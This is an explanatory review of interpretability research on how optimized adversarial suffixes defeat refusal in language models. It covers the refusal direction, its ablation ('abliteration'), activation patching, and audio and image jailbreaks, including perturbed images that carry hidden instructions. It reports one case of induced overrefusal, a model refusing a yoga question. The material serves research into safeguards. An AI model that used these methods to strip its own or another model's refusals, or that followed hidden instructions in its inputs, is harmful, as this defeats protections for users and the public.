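# What Optimized Adversarial Inputs Reveal About How Language Models Implement Refusal

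## Refusal, adversarial suffixes and the meaning of "localized"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search can find a short string that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model answer where it would have refused. This string is called an adversarial suffix, and it usually looks like gibberish to a human reader.

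Most work on adversarial suffixes treats them as a security problem, but they can also be used to study how refusal works. A suffix adds a few tokens that switch off refusal and leaves the request itself unchanged, so researchers can compare what happens inside the network with and without the suffix. They hope to learn whether refusal depends on a few identifiable parts of the model or on many at once.

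### How a model comes to refuse

Refusal here means that a model declines a request that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional approach as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model either complies in full or gives a flat refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

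Training of this kind usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make the replies in a set of example conversations more probable. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and few of these are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model gave safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a separate scoring model grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

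Neither stage specifies how the network should tell a harmful request from a harmless one. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to associate refusal with whatever wording accompanies it in the training data, including innocent wording, and so refuse benign requests that share it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, and that the difference drops sharply after that. This is why so much of the research on suffixes focuses on the moment just before the reply begins.

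Some developers have moved away from flat refusals. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a partial answer or a safe alternative can score higher than a flat refusal. The suffix search and the measurements both need access to a model's internals, so interpretability work on suffixes has mostly used smaller models with public weights, and these still give flat refusals.

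### From a request to the first reply token

Suppose a user types "Write a fake invoice that will fool an accountant." Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and wraps them in a chat template. The template adds a fixed marker before the user's text and fixed tokens after it that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's. In this section, "template tokens" means only the fixed tokens after the user's text, which matter most for refusal.

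The model, a transformer, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer of the network then reads the stream and adds something to it, so that at any depth

stream = token's starting vector + the sum of everything that earlier layers have added.

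*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless a later component cancels it.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. At a given position, the head compares the stream there with the streams at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then applies a fixed linear map to each of those streams, takes the weighted sum of the results, and adds it to the stream at the given position. Each layer has many heads, which run in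 parallel.

The other component is the feed-forward block, which consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the stream and adds its own vector, scaled by its activity. The block handles each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, so only attention can carry information about the word "fake" from the middle of the request to the place where the reply begins.

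After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final template token by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has a probability of 0.97 and "Sure" has 0.01, the model will almost certainly refuse.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because the suffix comes after the request, the residual streams at the request's positions are identical with and without it, so the model encodes the words "fake invoice" there in the same way. The suffix can change only what the model computes at the suffix's own positions and later ones, the first of which are the template tokens.

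### The suffix and its objective

The standard recipe comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They chose a target opening for the reply, an affirmative phrase that restates the request ("Sure, here is a fake invoice"), and defined a loss:

loss = −log p(target opening | request + suffix).

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A search then swaps tokens in the suffix to lower the loss, using gradients to estimate how a swap would affect it.

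In an invented example, without a suffix, a model gives the three tokens of an opening probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0081, and the loss is 4.8. A suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95 makes the product 0.72 and the loss 0.33. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first token, because the next words of the phrase were already likely once the reply had begun with "Sure".

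Zou and colleagues optimized the suffix only to make this opening more likely, relying on the observation that a model tends to continue complying once it has begun. They restated the request in the target because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would also make "Sure" more likely, but would be useless as an attack.

The loss in a suffix search specifies only the first words of the output. It has no term for harmfulness, refusal or any internal part of the model. This matters for anyone using suffixes to study refusal, because the search can succeed through any internal process that produces those words. In feature visualization, by contrast, researchers optimize an input to activate one chosen unit, so they know the internal target in advance.

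Some suffixes work on only one request. A universal suffix works on many requests it wasn't optimized on, and its universality is the share of test requests on which it succeeds. Zou and colleagues sought universal suffixes by lowering the summed loss over several requests at once, but a suffix optimized on a single request can also be universal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimized 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each against a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful instructions and had an automatic grader score the replies from 0 to 1, with 0.65 as the threshold for success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the grader and the test requests.

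Suffixes are most interesting as evidence when they are universal. A suffix that works for one request may exploit an accident of its wording, but one that works for hundreds of requests about unrelated crimes must act on something those requests share. That could be the mechanism that produces refusal, the template tokens repeated in every prompt, or a general tendency to begin with "Sure".

### The refusal direction

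To see whether a suffix has affected refusal inside the model, researchers need something to measure. The usual choice is a direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each of 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the stream at the template tokens. For each layer and each template position they averaged the two sets of activations and subtracted:

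r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

This yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Using separate validation requests, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal when removed or added and had little effect on the model's other behaviour.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the mean activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between the means is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The harmful mean projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless mean to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

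Now suppose one harmful request produces the activation (5, 4), which projects to 6.2, close to the harmful average. Appending a suffix changes the activation at the same template token to (4, 0), which projects to 2.4, most of the way down to the harmless average. On this measure, the suffix has suppressed the refusal signal.

We can ablate, or remove, the direction using the same numbers. Subtracting 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 4.96) from (5, 4) leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose projection onto the direction is exactly zero. The part at right angles to the direction does not change.

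Projection discards much of the information in an activation. The activation (9, 1) also projects to 6.2, although it is far from (5, 4), and a stream with thousands of dimensions has much more room for such differences. The subtraction has a subtler problem. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect the model detecting harm, preparing to refuse, or some mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues call the direction "refusal" because of what happened when they intervened on it, and the difference of means alone would not have justified the name.

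### Four senses of "localized"

Researchers call a mechanism localized when few parts of the model implement it and distributed when many do. Either label is ambiguous unless they specify what counts as a part. The literature on refusal uses four largely independent definitions.

The first sense of "localized" is token position. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that safety decisions in many models rely too heavily on information gathered at the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related pattern: researchers can read a model's assessment of harm far more cleanly from the tokens that open the assistant's turn than from the tokens of the reply. Part of this follows from the architecture. A model computes the first reply token only from the residual stream at the last template token, so at that step every behaviour of every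 chat model is localized in position. Later reply tokens can attend directly to the request, so a finding that the template tokens still determine whether the model refuses at that stage goes beyond what the architecture guarantees.

Refusal can also be localized by layer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, each by three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. In the Llama and Qwen models, the separation between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers under plain fine-tuning and preference optimization. Under reasoning-based training, it rose gradually through the network with no sharp peak. But when the team copied activations from one run into another to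 measure each layer's causal effect, the effect peaked in late layers under every method. The two measures therefore locate refusal differently. The late peak may not mean that refusal is computed there, because the residual stream at a late layer already contains everything the earlier layers wrote.

The same experiments illustrate localization by component (attention head or feed-forward block). In Llama 3.1 8B after plain fine-tuning, a single attention head near the end of the network had the largest effect of the components tested, at −0.33, and it pushed against refusal. After reasoning-based training, the feed-forward block of layer 31 dominated, with an effect of +0.90. Preference optimization spread the effect across feed-forward blocks. In Gemma 2 9B, every tested component had a similar effect after two of the three methods, between +0.24 and +0.47. Nguyen and colleagues started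 from the same base weights in each comparison, so the differences between methods within one architecture come from the training. All of these models refuse, but the components that matter in one may not matter in another trained from the same base weights.

Finally, how localized refusal is depends on the number of dimensions involved, and a single direction, as in the example above, is the most localized case. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead presents evidence for multi-dimensional cones, which are sets of directions built from several perpendicular ones. Any direction in such a cone controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Since a similarity of 1 means identical directions and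 0 means perpendicular ones, these directions are related but far from the same.

A behaviour that depends on only a few dimensions may still involve many components. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units to which researchers attribute behaviour, stress that a meaningful direction need not align with any individual neuron. For example, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) is one direction but uses both coordinates. In a stream of 4,000 dimensions, a single direction can use all 4,000 coordinates.

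It also reveals little about layers. A model with 30 layers might refuse whenever the projection onto r at the last template token exceeds 4, with each layer adding 0.2. The total is then 6, so the model refuses. This mechanism is localized in position (one token) and in dimension (one direction), but it is distributed across all the layers. Deleting any single layer's contribution leaves 5.8, and the model still refuses. In a second model, one attention head in layer 12 might write the whole 6. The projection at the end of the network is the same in both models, but removing that one head disables refusal in the second.

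Published experiments mix these senses of "localized" in this way. Arditi and colleagues narrowed refusal to one dimension, but removed that dimension at every layer and token position. Ben-Tov and colleagues narrowed the effect of suffixes to the template tokens by blocking attention from the suffix to those tokens in all layers at once. Neither experiment was designed to identify which layer is responsible, so reading "a single direction" or "the template tokens" as "a single place in the network" goes beyond the evidence.

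### Correlation, intervention, and what a cause has to be

The evidence for any of these claims can vary in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. Suppose a simple classifier, trained on activations from one layer, accurately predicts whether the model will refuse. This correlation shows that information about refusal is available at that layer, but it is equally consistent with an earlier layer driving both those activations and the refusal, while the layer itself contributes nothing. Ruling this out requires changing the layer's activations and observing what the model does. If refusal changes, the layer has an effect, at least on the prompts tested.

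An intervention can show that a part of the model is sufficient for refusal, meaning that activating it causes refusal, or that it is necessary, meaning that refusal fails without it. Researchers commonly test both with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters.

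A model may refuse a request in a plain run but comply when a suffix is added. If copying the output of head A from the plain run into the suffix run makes the model refuse, that output was sufficient to restore refusal. If copying the head's output from the suffix run into the plain run breaks refusal, the original output was necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show how much the two answers can differ. Suppose that refusal occurs if head A or head B sends a signal, and that the suffix blocks both signals. Restoring either head alone brings refusal back. But breaking only one head in the plain run changes nothing, because the other still sends its signal. An experimenter who ran only the second test would conclude that neither head matters. If refusal instead requires both heads, breaking either one stops refusal, and restoring only one does not bring it back.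 Real models contain redundancy of the first kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Joshi and colleagues hold claims of necessity to a stricter standard. They argue that a patching experiment establishes an average effect over a set of prompts, while "necessary" is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and "the mechanism" is a further claim that no other route exists. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They attribute this largely to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the results are unreliable. Their point applies to some of the central papers on refusal. Arditi and colleagues call their direction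 "both necessary and sufficient", having found that refusals fell when they removed it and rose when they added it. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't establish whether the model has other ways to refuse or how much the direction contributes on any one prompt.

An edit can also work well in a part of a model that has little to do with how the model ordinarily produces the answer, so we shouldn't infer a mechanism just from where an intervention succeeds. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for factual knowledge, rather than refusal, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used a form of activation patching to estimate which layers of the language model GPT-J carried each of 652 facts it knew, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The correlation between how strongly a layer seemed to carry a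 fact and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer where editors usually work, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and knowing where the fact seemed to be stored added 0.1 of a percentage point.

An adversarial suffix is an intervention too. It is short, but its effect inside the model is broad, because every head in every layer can read from it at every later position. It is also selected by a search for low loss. If either of two heads could produce refusal by itself, a suffix that silenced only one would leave the loss high, and the search would discard it. The remaining suffixes would silence both heads, interfere after their signals combine, or push towards "Sure" strongly enough to outweigh them.

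An optimized suffix shows one way refusal can fail, but it may not show how refusal normally works. If the suffix acts through the template tokens or along a single direction, refusal may always depend on those tokens or that direction. The same result could also appear if refusal were spread widely through the network and the suffix supplied a strong signal that no ordinary prompt contains. The reply begins with "Sure" in both cases, so only measurements inside the model can distinguish them.

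## Reading the optimized input itself

Before measuring anything inside a model, researchers can check whether the optimized input contains anything a person would recognize. Vision researchers have done this with images since about 2009. They found ways to make optimized images readable, but also found that a readable image can give a false impression of the network.

### Feature visualization in image networks

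Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The researcher first chooses something to excite, such as one neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image) or the score for an output class. The search starts from random noise. At each step it computes how a small change to every pixel would alter the chosen activation, and then moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

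new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation.

A simpler method is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit, but photographs contain both the features that cause the activation and features that often appear alongside them. If most of the dogs in the collection stand on grass, we can't tell from the search whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass. Optimizing an image from noise avoids this problem because the optimization adds only what raises the activation.

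Without further constraints, however, the result is a field of fine, repetitive patterns rather than a picture of a dog. These patterns activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues think they are closely related to adversarial examples, so they constrain the search. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise, though it also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step favours patterns that survive such changes. The strongest constraint uses a second network, trained on photographs, to restrict the search to images that resemble them. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the second network.

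The constraints on the search therefore partly determine what the optimized input looks like. The standard suffix search has no comparable constraint, so we should expect its output to look like noise, and we can infer little from that noise about whether the mechanism behind refusal is intelligible.

A single readable image can also mislead. One GoogLeNet unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, since its optimized image showed eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images for the same unit while requiring them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this reading, since the unit also responded to one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

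### What universal perturbations contain

The closest counterpart in vision to a universal suffix is a universal perturbation, a single pattern of small pixel changes that makes a classifier mislabel many images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared these patterns with ordinary perturbations, each optimized for one image. They mainly used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and photographs from ten broad classes.

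When magnified, the ordinary perturbations looked like noise, while the universal ones contained recognizable birds, cat heads and outlines of cars. These shapes accounted for much of the perturbations' effect. When Park and colleagues cut random patches out of each universal perturbation and tested them separately, the patches that fooled the classifier most often were the ones that looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas ordinary ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

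Universal perturbations are readable, but they contain far less of the information that classifiers use on real images than ordinary perturbations do. Park and colleagues tested this by building a training set in which only the perturbation connected an image to its label. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, added a perturbation towards that class and gave the photograph that class's label. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images could classify normal photographs only if the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real members of the class. The network reached 74.5% accuracy when trained with ordinary perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%.

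If the same is true of text, a universal suffix could be easier to interpret than one that works on a single request, but still exploit only a small part of what the model normally uses to decide whether to refuse. The comparison is loose because Park and colleagues required inputs to be universal during the search and Ben-Tov and colleagues did not.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, also checked their readings. They altered the internal state of an image generator, rather than altering pixels directly, to produce a patch that would fool a classifier when inserted into other images. They rewarded patches that looked realistic and penalized those that resembled the target class, which influenced how the patches looked. One patch that made the classifier mistake bees for flies was a set of coloured circles.

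Casper and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network associates coloured circles with flies by pasting a photograph of a traffic light, an ordinary object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The classifier had been 55% confident that the image showed a bee. With the traffic light added, it became 97% confident that the image showed a fly. The traffic light was not optimized against the network, so the result is evidence that the hypothesis captured something the classifier uses.

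### Visualizations unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) make the most serious criticism of feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Their formal version covers the converse, where two units have the same visualization but behave differently.

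To show that feature visualization is unreliable in this sense, they built a "fooling circuit" into Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. Three further units combine the signals. In simplified form, with k a very large number:

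B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C.

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B = 0 and C = 8, so A = 8 and the new unit behaves exactly like the feather unit. During feature visualization E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The search therefore produces a donut for a unit that does not respond to donuts in any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer and made the visualizations of its units show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

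Few developers would sabotage their own network like this, so the team also checked whether natural and optimized inputs take separate paths in an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared the network's activations for photographs of a class with those for an optimized visualization of that class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, a visualization of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

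Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points, which an ideal visualization finds, generally isn't enough to predict its values elsewhere. This holds even for quite restricted classes of function, such as convex ones. They still consider feature visualization useful, but they recommend it for generating hypotheses, not confirming them.

The criticism applies to suffixes whenever researchers use how a suffix defeats refusal to infer how refusal normally works. They are assuming that prompts with and without suffixes engage the same mechanism, and the corresponding assumption failed for most of the network in Inception-V1.

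### Optimizing text instead of images

Feature visualization and suffix attacks on language models share much of their machinery. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted the search of Zou and colleagues to excite chosen neurons instead of producing a chosen output. To keep the text readable, they maximized

activation − λ × average surprise,

where surprise is the negative log probability that a language model gives each successive token of the prompt, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

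The method showed that one neuron in the model Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to several such phrases together. A person reading these prompts would quickly guess the neuron's role, but the guess fits only activations above about 5. Many unrelated prompts activated the neuron more weakly. The results also depended on the random starting point, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs.

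*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports the same sensitivity to the starting point in Gemma 2 2B. Two optimized strings can therefore look different because their searches got stuck in different places, rather than because the model has two mechanisms. This problem is worse for text than for images because a search can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a token outright. Tokens that contribute little may survive because no tested replacement was better.

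More fluent prompts can also be less effective. When Thompson and colleagues optimized prompts to make "dog" the most likely next token, the most fluent one didn't work. The most effective prompt was mostly fragments of text and code, although it began with the word "canine". *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of optimization, notes that the search method Zou and colleagues used doesn't enforce fluency at all.

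A jailbreak also differs from feature visualization in that it usually has to suppress something, which affects how we can read it. Olah and colleagues observed that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely, so they preferred to optimize the class's raw score. The suffix loss uses a probability. Suppose a model chooses between only two first tokens, "I" with a score of 5 and "Sure" with a score of 1, so that softmax gives "Sure" a probability of about 0.02. Raising the score of "Sure" to 7 increases its probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the score of "I" to −1. In the second case, the suffix need not contain anything that suggests agreement. Suffixes do suppress the refusal direction, and it isn't clear what an input that suppresses something should look like to a reader.

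Gibberish may still affect the model consistently. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) studied nonsense prompts that make a model produce a chosen text. Prompts that two different search algorithms had optimized to elicit Wikipedia passages fell into the same cluster in a two-dimensional map of LLaMA2-7B's final-layer activations. This suggests that the model processes them similarly, but the map does not show what they have in common, which could simply be that they are unreadable.

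### Listening to audio jailbreaks and looking at image jailbreaks

Some models accept sound or images as well as text, and a search can adjust these inputs smoothly. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) optimized audio clips for SALMONN-7B, a model that answers questions about sound. Their target was 66 derogatory sentences, and they tested the clips alongside harmful written prompts that the model normally declines. SALMONN processes sound partly through the speech recognizer Whisper, so they could follow how Whisper transcribed each clip as the search progressed.

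The added sound was meaningless noise to a human listener, but Whisper increasingly transcribed it as hostile speech, often in the first person. It first transcribed one music clip as "Perfect Love" and, after 100 rounds, as a speaker announcing that he was a bigot. The transcript of another clip changed from a question about the world's highest mountain to a statement about hate "mounting in the world". Jumps in attack success sometimes coincided with especially unpleasant transcripts. An obvious interpretation is that the clip gives the attacked model a hateful persona, which it then keeps up in its reply.

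Gupta and colleagues' other results count against this as a full explanation. When they limited the changes to ones a listener would not notice, the transcripts matched those of the original clips, but attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of prompts, compared with 8% for random noise with no optimization. The effect therefore doesn't require hostile speech, although hostile speech may contribute when present. The content of the transcripts also reflects the optimization target, since hateful speech is a natural way to make hateful sentences more likely, while a search for "Sure, here is" would have no particular reason to produce it. All of these results come from one model.

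Image jailbreaks are usually harder to read, and Gupta and colleagues note that they typically contain no text. But Cui, Li and colleagues report recognizable structures such as letters and shapes in images they optimized under constraints (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026), much as Olah and colleagues' work would suggest.

An image's visible content may also have little to do with its effect. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes perturbed pictures that work like hidden instructions, for example to answer with a particular sentiment or in a particular language. Three vision-language models followed these instructions while still describing the pictures accurately, and their scores for relevance to the image averaged 96%. Someone who inspected only the visible scene, or only the model's description of it, would miss the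 perturbation that changed the answer.

### Translating suffixes into concepts

An unreadable suffix may still change the model's internal state in a way that people can describe. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built a vocabulary for such descriptions from 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts related to AI safety and alignment, such as overclaiming and honesty about one's limits. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, matched in setting, language and genre. As with the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories gives a direction for the pair.

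The team then optimized suffixes for 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, on each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last template token with and without the suffix, averaged it over the requests, and calculated for each concept direction v

shift = cos(average without suffix, v) − cos(average with suffix, v).

A shift of 0.20 could mean that the cosine similarity fell from 0.10 to −0.10. For each concept, they kept the layer with the largest change, then ranked all 1,036 concepts.

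In every model, suffixes moved activations away from concepts associated with safe behaviour and towards their opposites, including generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, the largest shifts included those from refusing to help with biological weapons towards helping, and from resisting hypothetical framings towards accepting them. These shifts are present before the model starts its reply.

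The researchers selected the concepts in the vocabulary for their relevance to safety, so the closest match was likely to sound relevant to safety. The match is therefore weak evidence that the suffix means something like "treat this as hypothetical". Llama 3.1 8B's ten largest shifts also included "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and "guilt" to "innocence", which have no obvious connection to a jailbreak. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a strong match can come from a nearby or correlated direction, and they recommend using the readings to generate hypotheses.

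One label, compliance with encoded requests, recurs across the models, but this may be simply because a string of gibberish looks like a code. The experiment compared requests with an optimized suffix to the same requests alone, so it can't separate what makes a suffix effective from what any unreadable string would do.

Differences between the models provide a better test. If the shifts explain compliance, they should be larger where the attack works, and reversing them should stop it. To reverse them, Scherbakov and colleagues added each of the five most shifted concept directions to the stream at the last template token, pushing it back towards the safe side. As a control, they added random directions of the same strength. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.5 as successful attacks.

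| AdvBench results from Scherbakov and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without suffix | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Attack success rate with suffix | 56.9% | 38.1% | 9.8% |
| Largest concept shift | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Mean harm score with suffix | 0.527 | 0.340 | 0.101 |
| Same, after adding concept directions | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
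| Same, after adding random directions | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.103 |

The concept labels are hardest to reconcile with the results for Gemma. Its largest shift matched Llama's, but its suffixes succeeded about a quarter as often. The shifts are averaged over all requests, and Gemma's suffixes failed on nine in ten, so much of the shift probably occurred on requests that Gemma refused. Cosine similarities may not be comparable between models, and Gemma might need a larger shift before it complies. Even so, a reader who saw only the list of shifted concepts would have predicted that the attack worked about as well on Gemma as on Llama. Adding the concept directions also had almost no effect on Gemma, although its harm score without a suffix was only 0.008.

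The evidence for the labels is stronger in the other two models. In Qwen3-8B, the concept directions nearly eliminated harmful replies. Random directions produced about a third of that reduction, which suggests that some of the effect comes from disturbing a fragile attack. In Llama, the reduction was smaller, but random directions produced almost none of it. The same intervention caused almost no refusals on 100 harmless requests, so it did not make the models refuse everything.

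This shows that the directions can counteract a suffix in two of the three models, but not that their labels describe what the suffix did. Many of the story pairs contrast a character who refuses with one who complies, so their directions may largely overlap with one another and with the refusal direction. Adding "refusal of help with biological weapons" could then restore refusal in a case of tax fraud through its general refusal component, without any contribution from the component specific to weapons. Casper and colleagues could test "coloured circles" with a traffic light because their description specified what else should fool the network. A comparable test of the concept labels would have to show that each label predicts something that a general loss of refusal does not.

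## Measuring the refusal signal at the end of the prompt

Concept labels describe a suffix's effect using about a thousand directions, but a simpler measurement uses only the refusal direction. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. Each time, the researcher projects the residual stream at the last template token onto the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and later studies have repeated and extended it.

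### Removing and adding the direction

The measurement means little unless the direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. When the researchers removed the direction throughout the network, the models largely stopped refusing and gave harmful answers.

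Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. One score was based on whether the reply contained stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and the other on whether a classifier judged the content unsafe. For example, one altered model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda and Epsom salt, which was neither a refusal nor harmful.

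Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities, lowering scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where every model's score fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

The results for Llama 2 suggest that the model can refuse without the direction, at least when instructed to be safe. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful replies to 79.9% of requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, but to only 22.6% when it also received its default system prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content. The rate for Qwen models changed little, even with Llama's system prompt.

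*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer open models with their predecessors and finds no consistent trend. After abliteration, the newer OLMo model refused 37 percentage points more often than the older one, while the two Mistral Small models refused about equally often.

The best place to extract the direction also varies, from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network in Arditi and colleagues' models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports on twelve models trained identically except for their random seeds. Removing each model's own direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests, but no single layer and position passed the selection tests in all twelve. Researchers therefore have to find the direction separately in each model before measuring how a suffix affects it.

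### The random-suffix control

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The suffix was universal for that model. They extracted the refusal direction from layer 15 of 24, at the last template token. They ran each of 128 harmful requests that the model refused in three ways: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a freshly sampled random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

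They measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. The similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

The control matters because any added text puts more tokens between the request and the template tokens and gives the attention heads more tokens to attend to. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how harmless padding affects a detector that identifies harm from the last token of a prompt. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, fell from 86.3 to 85.8 with 10 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. The loss is small for a short suffix, but without a control we would attribute it to the optimization.

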